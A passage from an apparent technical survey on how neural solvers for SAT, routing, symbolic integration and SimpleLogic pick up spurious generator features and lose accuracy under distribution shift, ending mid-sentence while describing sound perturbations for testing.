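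They also compared this with "generic" training data, in which the satisfiable formulas were planted evenly and the unsatisfiable ones had a different built-in contradiction. Accuracy on the benchmark then stayed just above chance however much data they added. They attribute this to the mismatch between the generic formulas and the benchmark, but a network that had learned clues left by the generator would produce the same flat curve.

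On harder formulas, the paper reports the share of clauses that the predicted assignment satisfies. For satisfiable formulas of medium difficulty, raising the number of training formulas from 250 to 10,000 raised this share from 94.4% to 99.0% for the NLocalSAT network and from 91.8% to 94.4% for QuerySAT. This looks less impressive given that a random assignment satisfies 87.5% of three-literal clauses on average. An assignment that satisfies 99% of the clauses in a 500-clause formula still violates five, and a formula is solved only if every clause is satisfied. The tests on hard 3-SAT formulas and on NeuroSAT-style formulas used the same kind of measure, so they don't show how well the networks would classify those formulas.

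Adding 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own training set slightly raised the score on the medium set, from 94.2% to 95.1% of clauses, which supports using the generator to supplement solver-labelled data. However, the paper warns that networks may overfit to "artifacts or regularities of the generation algorithm".

### Pairs of formulas that differ in one literal

Selsam and colleagues noted that it is easy to build SAT datasets in which "crude statistics" predict every label. To avoid this, they designed NeuroSAT's generator to produce pairs of formulas that have opposite labels but differ only in the sign of one literal.

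The pairs make any feature that ignores signs, such as the number of clauses, their lengths or how often each variable occurs, useless for predicting satisfiability. Both formulas in a pair have the same value x of such a feature, and exactly one of them is satisfiable. Each value therefore has equally many formulas of each label, so Pr(label = 1 | X = x) = 0.5. The same is true of any combination of these features, however complicated.

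Features that depend on signs can still differ within a pair. The last clause of the unsatisfiable formula conflicts with every solution of the earlier clauses, so its literals tend to go against the majority signs elsewhere. Flipping one of them makes the satisfiable formula slightly more consistent, so sign counts could carry some information. But each formula has about a thousand literals, and one flip is tiny compared with the variation between formulas. Selsam and colleagues also trained an LSTM on a simple encoding of the clauses and could not get its accuracy above 50%, even on its own training set. That suggests there was no easy clue to find, although the LSTM may have been poorly suited to the task.

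Mojžíšek and colleagues say the design ensures that classification "requires understanding the logical structure". This claim is too strong, because the pairs rule out only shortcuts based on features that the flip leaves unchanged. They also cite a review that found that networks trained on this generator transfer best to other sources of formulas, which is consistent with the pairs blocking many shortcuts.

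Their own study provides evidence that networks trained this way do perform a kind of search. They found that the embeddings change from round to round in a way that resembles solving a continuous version of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. In this version, variables can take intermediate values before settling on true or false.

In a stricter test, the networks had to output an assignment, and a formula counted as satisfiable only if the assignment satisfied every clause. Of the networks trained on known assignments, the best solved 68.8% of the satisfiable 40-variable formulas. A feature that reveals only whether a formula is satisfiable cannot raise this score, but the test would not rule out sign counting on simple planted formulas, where the signs also point to the solution.

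### Integrals with a recognisable length

The same problem affects tasks where the answer is not a yes or no. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained transformers to integrate functions and made the training examples in three ways:

- The forward method generates a random function and asks a computer algebra system for its integral, discarding the functions the system can't integrate.
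- The backward method generates a random function and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and the original function becomes the answer.
- A third method derives new integrals from known ones through integration by parts.

The backward method resembles planting, since it chooses the answer first. It is fast and its answers are always correct, but it tends to produce problems that are longer than their answers, because differentiation usually makes expressions longer. Backward problems average 70 symbols and their answers 21, while forward problems average 19 symbols and their answers 50.

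A network trained on backward examples solved 99.7% of new backward problems but only 27.5% of forward ones. It failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). A network trained on forward examples solved 96.2% of forward problems and 17.2% of backward ones. In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any of the network's 50 candidate answers was correct. Lample and Charton conclude that the backward network had learned that integration tends to shorten expressions. Adding examples from integration by parts to that network's training data raised its score on forward problems to 56.1%, and adding forward examples as well raised it to 94.3%.

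The paper became known because its network outperformed commercial software. On 500 backward problems, the network solved 99.6% and Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. But the same method generated the test problems and the network's training data, which gave the network an advantage over Mathematica. In *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, Davis (2019) calls the result impressive "as far as it goes", but stresses that it concerns a particular test set and that the network handles only a limited subset of the problems Mathematica can. Davis adds that the system depends entirely on existing symbolic mathematics software, so it is not a triumph of deep learning over symbolic methods.

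The networks may have learned something general despite their low scores across generators. The forward network integrated some functions that SymPy, which had produced its training answers, could not.

### SimpleLogic, where an exact solution fits inside the network

In all these examples, one could still blame the generator for leaving instances out or the network for being too weak. Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment that rules out both explanations. Their problem, SimpleLogic, gives a list of facts, a list of rules and a query, and asks whether the query follows. For example:

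- Facts: Alice is kind.
- Rules: If kind, then calm. If kind and calm, then brave. If brave and proud, then famous.

"Alice is brave" follows in two steps. "Alice is famous" does not follow, because nothing establishes that Alice is proud, so its label is "false". Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, and needs up to six reasoning steps. The adjectives carry no meaning, and all sentences follow fixed templates.

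A simple algorithm called forward chaining solves every such problem in polynomial time. It starts with the facts, adds everything the rules allow, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT, a 12-layer transformer language model from 2018, can carry out this algorithm. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer organises the input and each later layer performs one step. The resulting network solved every problem of up to ten steps. Training could therefore, in principle, have found the correct algorithm.

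Zhang and colleagues then wrote two generators. Rule-Priority (RP) draws random facts and rules and computes the label by forward chaining. Label-Priority (LP) first selects which adjectives will be true and then draws facts and rules consistent with that selection. Both generators are fast, always produce correct labels, and can produce every problem in SimpleLogic. The researchers trained and tested BERT on 560,000 problems from each generator, with equal numbers at each reasoning depth. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

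| Reasoning depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on LP, tested on LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 66.9 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 53.0 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 54.2 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 59.5 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 69.2 | 99.0 |

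At depth 6, the network trained on RP scored 95.5% on RP and 57.3% on LP. The network trained on LP did worst at depth 2 and improved at greater depths, which suggests that long chains of reasoning were not its only weakness. A network trained on both scored 95.6% on the mixture at depth 6. But when Zhang and colleagues changed LP slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy fell to 55.2%.

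Forward chaining gives the right answer on instances from any generator, so the trained networks had not learned it. SimpleLogic is not NP-hard, and both generators are efficient and complete, so spurious features can arise even when the problem is not hard and the generator is complete. A complete generator can produce every instance, but training depends mostly on the instances it produces often.

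### The number of rules as a clue

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to a simple feature, the number of rules. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but can never invalidate a proof, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true" more often. In the RP data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. The same trend appears in LP and under uniform sampling, but its shape differs, so guesses tuned to one distribution go wrong on another.

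To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of RP in which half the problems at each rule count were true, keeping the total size and the distribution of rule counts the same. At depth 6, the network trained on ordinary RP scored 88.3% on the balanced problems, down from 95.5% on ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on the rule count can explain this drop, but the balanced set also seems to be somewhat harder. Even the network trained on the balanced set scored lower on it (94.4%) than on ordinary RP (97.0%). Reliance on the rule count probably explains most of the 7.2-point drop, but not all of it.

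Balancing also raised accuracy on the other generator, LP, from 57.3% to 68.1% at depth 6. The two training sets had the same size and the same mix of rule counts, so this is strong evidence that the rule count had been lowering accuracy. But the gain closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% that a network trained on LP reached. The rest may be due to other spurious features or to kinds of proof that are common in LP and rare in RP, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

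### Why balancing gets expensive

The balanced dataset took ten times as much sampling as the original. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature value have the more common label. To balance them, one can keep all the problems with the rarer label and an equal number of the others, which is a fraction 2(1 − p) of the total. Keeping the dataset at its original size then requires sampling

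k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems. At 80 rules, p is 0.927, so only about 15% of the problems survive and k is about 6.8. At higher rule counts the labels are even more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times the original sampling, or 200 hours on a 40-core machine. They stopped at 80, which covered 90% of the problems.

Other features also predict the label. More facts make a "true" answer more likely, for the same reason as more rules. Longer rules make it less likely, because all of a rule's conditions must hold before it applies. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the "branching factor", the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a rule with one adjective. Combining features makes the label more predictable and balancing more expensive:

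| Feature values in RP | Share of "true" answers | Sampling needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are lower bounds, since each row balances only one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features at once is infeasible. Their figures support this for their own method, which discards surplus problems. A more efficient method might still work if it built balanced problems directly, as NeuroSAT's paired generator does for every feature that ignores signs.

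### Balancing by symmetry

Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, found a case where balancing was easy. They studied an existing dataset of a million satisfiable formulas with at most five variables, where a network has to output a satisfying assignment for each formula. The formulas have a tree structure rather than being in CNF, and each operator joins a left part and a right part. The random generator had made the right parts much larger than the left ones.

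This lopsidedness is unrelated to what the formulas mean, because all the two-sided operators in the dataset, such as "and" and "or", give the same result when their sides are swapped. Yet networks trained on the original data lost at least 25% of their accuracy on mirrored formulas. Langedijk and colleagues removed the imbalance by rearranging the existing trees, without discarding formulas or sampling new ones.

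After rebalancing, all the architectures they tried produced correct assignments for at least 87% of the standard test set. About half of all complete assignments satisfy the average formula, which makes this result less impressive. They then removed particular combinations of operators from the training data. Standard transformers trained without examples of "not" applied to some other operator, such as "or", failed on even the simplest formulas with that combination. Rebalancing had not been enough to make them learn a general rule for negation.

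## How solvers perform when the size, structure or source of instances changes

The SimpleLogic networks failed on a new generator even though the problem was easy and a correct algorithm would have fitted inside them. With NP-hard problems it is harder to tell why a solver does worse on unfamiliar instances. Its training distribution may have been too narrow. The model may be unable to represent good solutions to the new instances, for example because it has too few layers for a large map. Or the new instances may be harder for every solver, in which case a lower score is no sign of poor generalisation. Each explanation has a control that tests for it:

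| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training distribution | Train the same model on instances like the new ones | Most of the loss disappears |
| Limited model | Keep the training data and change the model, for example by adding layers | Most of the loss disappears |
| Harder instances | Run a good classical solver on the same instances | The classical solver gets worse too |

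More than one explanation can be true at once, and few studies run all three controls. These studies' results reflect ordinary shifts rather than the worst case, because nobody chose the instances to make a particular solver fail.

### Larger maps

In the travelling salesman problem, adding cities to a map of fixed size brings neighbouring cities closer together. If N cities are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1, the average distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is about 1/(2√N), which is 0.05 for 100 cities and 0.005 for 10,000. A network trained only on 100-city maps has learned what counts as a short edge at a scale that is wrong for a larger map, where it also has to choose among many more cities.

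Solvers trained on small maps lose accuracy on larger ones, according to a 2022 paper by Joshi, Cappart, Rousseau and Laurent, cited in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026). The 2022 paper also found that training from scratch on large maps takes too many samples, but that a model trained on small maps improves with further training on large ones.

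Davidovitch and colleagues tested whether newer solvers, mainly diffusion solvers, still have this weakness. These networks learn to restore optimal tours that have been corrupted, for example by hiding some of the edges. On a new map, the network fills in a whole tour, and a local search then removes obvious detours. The table gives average optimality gaps for maps larger than the labelled training maps. LKH-3, a leading classical heuristic, was run at its fastest setting.

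| Solver | 100 → 500 cities | 500 → 1,000 cities | 1,000 → 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSCO | 3.88% | 0.245% | 24.97% |
| MaskCO | 3.99% | 0.662% | 5.26% |
| DIFUSCO | 3.27% | 2.27% | 3.18% |
| ResizeCO | 0.329% | 0.208% | 2.05% |
| LKH-3 | 0.118% | 0.139% | 0.085% |

LKH-3 took longer on larger maps, but its gap hardly changed, so the learned solvers' losses are not due to larger maps worsening every solver's results. Running GenSCO with ten times as many correction cycles lowered its gap at 10,000 cities only from 24.97% to 24.38%. All four learned solvers did better at 1,000 cities after training on 500 than at 500 cities after training on 100. How far the test size is from the training size seems to matter more than the test size itself.

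Davidovitch and colleagues propose ResizeCO, a solver that starts from a network trained on small solved maps and continues with reinforcement learning on larger unsolved ones, using tour length as the reward. Comparing results with and without this extra training directly tests the narrow-training explanation. Without it, the gap rose from 0.329% to 2.71% at 500 cities and from 0.208% to 0.774% at 1,000, so most of the loss came from the training distribution.

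The architecture mattered less. ResizeCO's network adds information about each city's neighbours to every layer, and replacing it with a plain transformer raised the gap to only 0.521% at 500 cities. However, after training on 100-city maps, the plain transformer gave most weight to nearby cities on maps of that size but no longer did so on maps of 1,000 cities.

In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) varied the number and width of layers while keeping the training data fixed, using only maps of 100 uniformly scattered cities. They tested on random maps and on TSPLIB, a standard library of maps from many sources.

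| Layers | Width | 100 random cities | 1,000 random cities | TSPLIB, under 500 cities | TSPLIB, over 500 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 0.464% | 2.172% | 2.582% | 7.249% |
| 6 | 512 | 0.190% | 1.291% | 1.553% | 4.127% |
| 42 | 128 | 0.070% | 0.869% | 1.364% | 3.631% |
| 42 | 512 | 0.035% | 0.576% | 0.811% | 1.942% |

A better model therefore closes much of the gap at 1,000 cities without training on larger maps. The improvement does not come only from extra parameters, since a model with 96 narrow layers reached 0.991% at 1,000 cities, while one with six wider layers reached 2.172%, and both had about 1.3 million parameters.

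Even the largest model's gap was 16 times as large on 1,000-city maps as on 100-city maps. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap fell 13-fold on 100-city maps but less than fourfold on 1,000-city maps. Narrow training and limited models both contribute to this difference, and a stronger model makes the effect of narrow training easier to overlook because its scores improve fastest on maps like those it was trained on.

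In vehicle routing, the choice of classical solver as a control affects how much harder large instances appear. The problem resembles the TSP, except that several vehicles with limited capacity serve the customers from a depot. Ba and colleagues ran two classical heuristics, HGS and AILS-II, on benchmark instances. The average gap of HGS, the usual baseline in papers on learned solvers, rose from 0.29% below 1,000 customers to 7.86% above 10,000. For AILS-II it rose from 0.57% to only 1.58%. AILS-II handles large instances well, so the rise in HGS's gap doesn't show that they are much harder for all solvers. Only six instances had more than 10,000 customers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

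A weak baseline can also make a learned solver look better than it is. At 10,000 customers, ResizeCO's routes were 0.096% shorter than the HGS reference routes. This is a good result, but it means the reference routes were not optimal, so a gap near zero does not mean that ResizeCO's routes are close to optimal.

### Larger formulas

Learned SAT solvers lose accuracy more abruptly as formulas grow. Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, trained NeuroSAT on different selections of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, all from NeuroSAT's own paired generator. The networks classified 93% to 96% of new formulas correctly at the training sizes, 65% to 74% with 40 to 100 variables, and 54% to 59% with 100 to 200. Guessing would give 50%. Classical solvers handle formulas of this size easily, as the CaDiCaL timings by Gal and colleagues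 showed.

One possible reason is that the network stops too early. In a graph neural network, information travels one edge per round, so distant variables in a larger formula may need more rounds to affect one another. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested this by having trained NeuroSAT networks search for a satisfying assignment, rather than just classify the formula, for 32 rounds, 512 rounds, and twice as many rounds as the formula has variables. Scaling the rounds with the formula worked as well as 512 rounds and much better than 32. Part of the apparent failure on larger formulas therefore comes from running too few rounds, and can be fixed without retraining.

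The networks had trained on random formulas with up to 256 variables, and their success rate fell at 1,024 variables even with more rounds. Skenderi and colleagues ran classical heuristics on the same formulas. The best was focused Metropolis search (FMS), which repeatedly picks a violated clause and considers flipping one of its variables. It always accepts a flip that reduces the number of violated clauses, and sometimes accepts one that increases it. FMS performed steadily as formulas grew. It was also faster, averaging 1.8 seconds on formulas with 1,024 variables and 4.1 clauses per variable, compared with 15 for NeuroSAT and 134 for QuerySAT, the solver that adjusts its proposed assignment at every step.

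Networks inside classical solvers have held up better. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026), a network suggests the order in which CaDiCaL or MiniSat should assign variables. It was trained on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables but saved time on formulas with up to 200, occasionally cutting solving time by more than half. *SAT-ACT* (2026) describes a network that guides such choices during the search. On NeuroSAT-style formulas harder than those it was trained on, it reduced the number of contradictions the solver ran into by 28%. The reduction was smaller on formulas with a community structure. These tests are easier to pass because the network only has to be useful on average. A 28% drop in contradictions also does not mean a 28% drop in solving time, because running the network takes time.

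### Formulas with a different structure

In formulas from industry, variables often form communities that share many clauses internally and few with other communities. Fu and colleagues assembled 11 kinds of formula, including random formulas, encodings of graph problems, artificial formulas designed to imitate industrial ones, and some real industrial formulas. They then computed structural measures such as these:

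- Modularity measures how clearly a graph divides into communities.
- Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has no cycles.
- Fractal dimension measures how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover the graph falls as the boxes get larger.
- Entropy depends on how the connections are spread over the nodes.

For each measure, one network was trained on the training formulas below the average value and another on those above it. Entropy made the biggest difference in the size test above. On formulas with 40 to 100 variables, the network trained on the high-entropy half scored 73.8% and the one trained on the low-entropy half scored 64.8%, a difference of 9 points. The difference was 6.6 points for treewidth and 2.5 for modularity.

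These figures do not prove that entropy or treewidth matters independently of size, because both tend to rise with the number of variables. The high halves therefore probably contain more of the larger formulas, so networks trained on them would face a smaller change in size. Splitting formulas with the same number of variables by entropy or treewidth would settle the question.

Changing the kind of formula lowered scores more than these splits did. Fu and colleagues trained another graph neural network, GIN, on NeuroSAT-style formulas. It scored between 88% and 94% on random 3-SAT, depending on the split, but only 48% to 60% on graph colouring and 47% to 54% on graph automorphism, which asks whether a graph can be mapped onto itself. It scored 57% to 86% on industrial formulas, but the test set had only 12 of them.

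None of the measures predicted these failures well. The choice between low and high modularity changed average accuracy across all unfamiliar kinds of formula by less than half a point in each of three networks. Entropy made a difference of 2.3 to 6.7 points, but the low-entropy half gave better results, the reverse of the size test. Results varied considerably between training runs, so only the largest of these differences is clear.

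Training on instances similar to the target helped in some cases. For example, random 3-SAT has a low fractal dimension, and GIN did better on it after training on the half of the instances with low fractal dimension (92.0%) than on the high half (88.3%). For graph automorphism, training on instances with similar modularity did not help. Fu and colleagues suggest that combinations of properties may matter, or that these measures do not capture the properties that affect the networks.

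Fu and colleagues appended clauses that CaDiCaL learns during its search to the training formulas, making them about 16% longer on average. NeuroSAT trained on these formulas classified 99.9% of random 3-SAT formulas correctly when the test formulas also included learned clauses, and 50.0% when they did not. Learned clauses follow logically from the original ones, so they do not change whether a formula is satisfiable, and a network that could decide satisfiability would not need them. NeuroSAT had probably learned to infer the answer from the learned clauses, since those derived from an unsatisfiable formula eventually lead to an obvious contradiction.

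Switching to another architecture would probably not fix this. Fu and colleagues report that different graph neural networks performed about equally well on an earlier benchmark, G4SATBench, though these networks may share a limitation. G4SATBench provides little evidence about changes in structure because, although it uses seven generators, it tests generalisation only across different numbers of variables.

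### Real maps in place of random ones

Most learned routing solvers train on cities scattered uniformly over a square. Ba and colleagues collected 228 maps that look quite different: TSPLIB instances, maps of the cities in 27 countries, layouts from chip design, and artificial maps with clustered cities. Each solver used one trained model for all the maps and built its tours greedily, without search techniques that could compensate for a weak network. The table shows each solver's average gap over the maps it completed.

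| Solver | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEHD | 4.85% | 20.13% | 49.35% |
| BQ | 5.00% | 19.03% | 52.00% |
| L2R | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% |
| Random insertion | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% |
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% |

Random insertion adds cities in random order, each where it lengthens the tour least. It beat LEHD and BQ on all but the smallest maps. LEHD ran out of memory or otherwise failed on 39 of the 50 largest maps, and BQ on 46, so their averages in the last column leave out most of those maps. L2R completed every map and stayed below 10%, so a sharp decline is not inevitable. It narrows the choice at each step to a small set of candidates, which keeps the decision similar as maps grow.

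On uniformly scattered maps of 1,000 cities, LEHD's gap was only 3.1%. But the maps in the middle column have up to 10,000 cities, so both size and source differ in this comparison. Luo and colleagues' results separate the two effects better. Their smallest model had a gap of 1.559% on random maps of 500 cities and 2.582% on TSPLIB maps with fewer than 500, so size cannot explain the higher gap. The TSPLIB maps were not unusually hard either, since LKH-3's average gap rounds to zero on Ba and colleagues' small maps, which include them.

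The effect of the source is sometimes less visible. On TSPLIB maps of 400 to 657 cities, MaskCO's gap was 3.17%, no higher than on random maps of 500 cities, while ResizeCO's gap rose from 0.33% to 1.26%. When a change in size has already raised a solver's gap by several points, a change in the map's layout may add little.

Ba and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting on a narrow training distribution rather than to a fundamental limit of learned solvers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a solver on clustered or real maps. Overfitting also cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest of Luo and colleagues' deeper models, trained on the same uniform maps, reduced the gap on small TSPLIB maps from 2.582% to 0.811%.

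### Harder instances of the same size

Some instances are hard because of how tightly constrained they are. Large random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and small ones at a somewhat higher ratio. Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on small formulas at a ratio of 4.7 and tested it at five ratios.

| Clauses per variable | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
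| Accuracy | 97.6% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% |

NeuroSAT did worst at the ratio it was trained on and better the further the test ratio was from it. A shift can therefore raise a score by making instances easier, so a stable score is reassuring only if the shifted instances are at least as hard as the originals.

Skenderi and colleagues studied hardness more systematically by comparing 3-SAT with 4-SAT, which has four literals per clause and is harder for known algorithms close to its threshold. They trained separate networks for each problem and measured the share of satisfiable formulas with up to 256 variables that each solver solved. They treated a formula as satisfiable if any of their methods had solved it.

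| Solver | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| FMS | 99.98% | 95.2% |

The classical heuristics also did worse on 4-SAT, so part of the networks' decline is due to harder formulas. But NeuroSAT lost 37 points, while FMS lost only five. Narrow training probably doesn't explain the difference, because the networks had trained on 4-SAT formulas of the same sizes and ratios, although only half as many as for 3-SAT. The most likely cause is the models themselves or the way they train.

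The study also estimated each solver's algorithmic threshold, the highest ratio of clauses to variables at which the solver would still succeed on typical formulas as their size grows without limit. For 4-SAT, solutions typically exist up to a ratio of 9.93. FMS reached about 9.8, QuerySAT 9.1 and NeuroSAT at most 8.1. The thresholds were much closer together for 3-SAT, at 4.2 for FMS, 4.1 for QuerySAT and 3.8 for NeuroSAT. Many earlier papers on learned solvers tested only 3-SAT, which makes the networks look more competitive than they are on harder problems.

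An older experiment on graph colouring removed distribution shift altogether. Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, took a random graph with 250 nodes and an average of 40 neighbours per node, and ten possible colours. A colouring σ has an energy H(σ), the number of edges whose ends have the same colour. The aim was to draw colourings with probability

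P(σ) ∝ exp(−H(σ)/T),

where a lower temperature T favours colourings with fewer conflicts. This is more demanding than finding one good colouring, because the sampler must produce all kinds of colouring in the right proportions.

The usual method, local Monte Carlo, changes one node at a time and becomes extremely slow at low temperatures. The hope was that a network could propose entire colourings instead. If Q(σ) is the probability that the network proposes σ, the sampler moves from an old colouring to a new one with probability

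min[1, P(new) Q(old) / (P(old) Q(new))].

This rule corrects the network's errors, but if Q is a poor match for P, the sampler rejects almost every proposal. Ciarella and colleagues first tried the method on an easier problem, a spin glass of 100 interacting magnets on a flat grid. The sampler accepted nearly every proposal and was about 100 times faster than local Monte Carlo at the lowest temperature where they could compare the two.

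The method failed on graph colouring, even when the researchers trained the network on up to 100,000 correctly drawn colourings of the same graph at the same temperature. The acceptance rate still fell exponentially as the temperature dropped, and the method was already useless at T = 0.5. Narrow training cannot explain the failure, because the training and target distributions were identical. Local Monte Carlo could still draw correct samples at T = 0.3, so the task was not impossible. More expressive networks overfitted and did no better. Larger networks with far more data might have succeeded, but the researchers saw no clear path to improvement.

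### Why differential equations are easier to test

Distribution shift is easier to study in neural networks that replace numerical solvers for differential equations, because an ordinary solver can compute accurate answers for new settings with a manageable amount of computation. Researchers can therefore train on a chosen range of parameters, starting conditions or shapes and test outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) did this for two chemicals that react and spread, training on 900 cases with random starting conditions and testing on regular geometric patterns. The errors of two networks that learned only from data grew by orders of magnitude, while the error of the paper's own method, NOVA, rose from 0.0029 to 0.0046. NOVA refits its last layer to the governing equation for each new case, which requires no solved examples.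 In SAT, an assignment can similarly be checked against the formula's clauses, but one that violates few clauses may still be far from a solution, and the formula may have no solution.

### When a narrow solver is enough

A solver that fails on unfamiliar instances may still be the right one to use, for example at a delivery company that serves the same city every day. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, argue that no solver can be efficient on every instance of an NP-hard problem, so the main test of a solver should be how well it fits its training distribution. For a network of fixed capacity, they expect some trade-off between performance on that distribution and robustness to others.

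Evidence from SAT supports specialisation. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes AutoModSAT, which adapts the rules of a classical solver to one domain. The adapted solvers also did well on new instances from their own domains, including 1,060 formulas about Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes through every node of a graph). Only some of the rules transferred to other domains.

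Thyssens and colleagues modeled a routing test on a company with regular customers. They generated a fixed base map, usually with 10,000 locations, and drew 100 locations from it for each training and test instance. They compared training on these instances with training on new maps of the same type. Training on the base map reduced the gap to classical heuristics in 13 of 24 comparisons, about what chance would give. It helped in 11 of 12 comparisons on two kinds of map made by distorting a uniform scatter of points, but in only two of 12 on uniform and clustered maps.

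The results on uniform maps show a problem with the comparison. A hundred locations drawn from 10,000 uniformly scattered ones look almost exactly like a hundred new ones, so training on the base map and training on new maps should give nearly equal results. Yet the solver POMO had a gap of 1.22% after training on the base map and 0.14% after training on new maps. The training runs probably differed in something besides the data, such as their length, and that could have affected the other comparisons too.

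Some learned solvers reportedly beat classical ones. On one clustered set of vehicle-routing instances, the best learned solver was reported to find routes 4.2% shorter than those of HGS with 50 seconds per instance. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.29% average gap that Ba and colleagues measured for HGS on instances with fewer than 1,000 customers. LKH-3 also came within 0.22% of HGS on the same clustered set, so if the result is right, both classical solvers were about 4% from the optimum on instances with just 100 customers. An exact solver could check this. Learned solvers beat HGS by this much on only one of the seven vehicle-routing test sets.

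The practical case for a specialised solver also depends on the application staying the same. But a delivery company gains customers, and its orders change with the seasons. Thyssens and colleagues tested new selections of locations from a fixed base map, so their results do not show how quickly a specialised solver would lose its advantage as the map changed.

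## Perturbations that keep the correct answer known

Testing a solver on unfamiliar instances requires knowing their correct answers, which take a lot of computation to find for hard problems. Geisler and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a solved instance and changing it in ways that make the new answer easy to derive from the old one. They call such a change, or perturbation, sound if the correct answer to the new instance is provably known, and efficient if finding that answer doesn't require a solver. One solved instance can then yield a huge number of test instances.

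Let x be an instance with answer Y, let G(x, Y) be the set of changed instances that a rule allows, and let h give the correct answer to each changed instance x̃. The worst-case loss of a solver f around x is

max ℓ(f(x̃), h(x̃, x, Y)) over all x̃ in G(x, Y),

where ℓ measures how wrong the output is. Adversarial accuracy is the share of instances the solver still gets right after a search for the worst x̃.

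The alternative is to run an exact solver on every candidate. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, do this to find instances that take classical solvers as long as possible. They choose sizes at which a random instance takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, and a full search tries 100,000 candidates. This would take about three to six hours of computing at the starting speed, but candidates take longer to solve as the search succeeds. Their method can use any instance, but only at sizes where exact solvers are fast. Sound perturbations allow fewer changes but need only one solver call per original instance.

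### Why a small change is not enough

The idea of perturbing inputs comes from image classification, where researchers slightly alter a picture's pixels, usually within some maximum distance r, and check whether the classifier's output changes. They assume that an alteration too small for people to notice doesn't change the correct label. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) shows images whose correct label changes when 4.5% of the pixels are altered. If r is large enough, a picture can become a plain grey square, which has no correct label.

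A combinatorial instance stays valid even after a drastic change, since any list of clauses is a formula and any set of points is a map. But a tiny change can change the correct answer. Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Augment with Care* that flipping one literal can make a satisfiable formula from NeuroSAT's generator unsatisfiable. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) note in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* that changing a small part of a map can also change the best route considerably. Keeping a perturbation small therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer stays known, so the guarantee has to come from the kind of change made.

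### Three rules for satisfiability

For a satisfiable formula, the rule requires one known satisfying assignment. Literals can be added or removed anywhere, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that this assignment makes true. The assignment then still satisfies every clause. Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

with the assignment x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1. Both literals in the first clause are true, so either can go. In the second clause only x₃ is true, so x₃ has to stay, but x₂ can go and ¬x₁ can come in. One permitted result is

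(¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃).

The original formula has four satisfying assignments, the new one has three, and they share only two. The rule guarantees only that the chosen assignment also satisfies the new formula.

Removing x₃ from the original formula would leave (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂), which the known assignment does not satisfy. The new formula is still satisfiable, with x₁ = x₂ = 1, but finding that out requires solving it. The rule is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and it excludes many changes that would keep the formula satisfiable.

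For an unsatisfiable formula, one option is to delete literals. Each literal in a clause is one way to satisfy the clause, so deleting some of them can only make the formula harder to satisfy. For example, the formula

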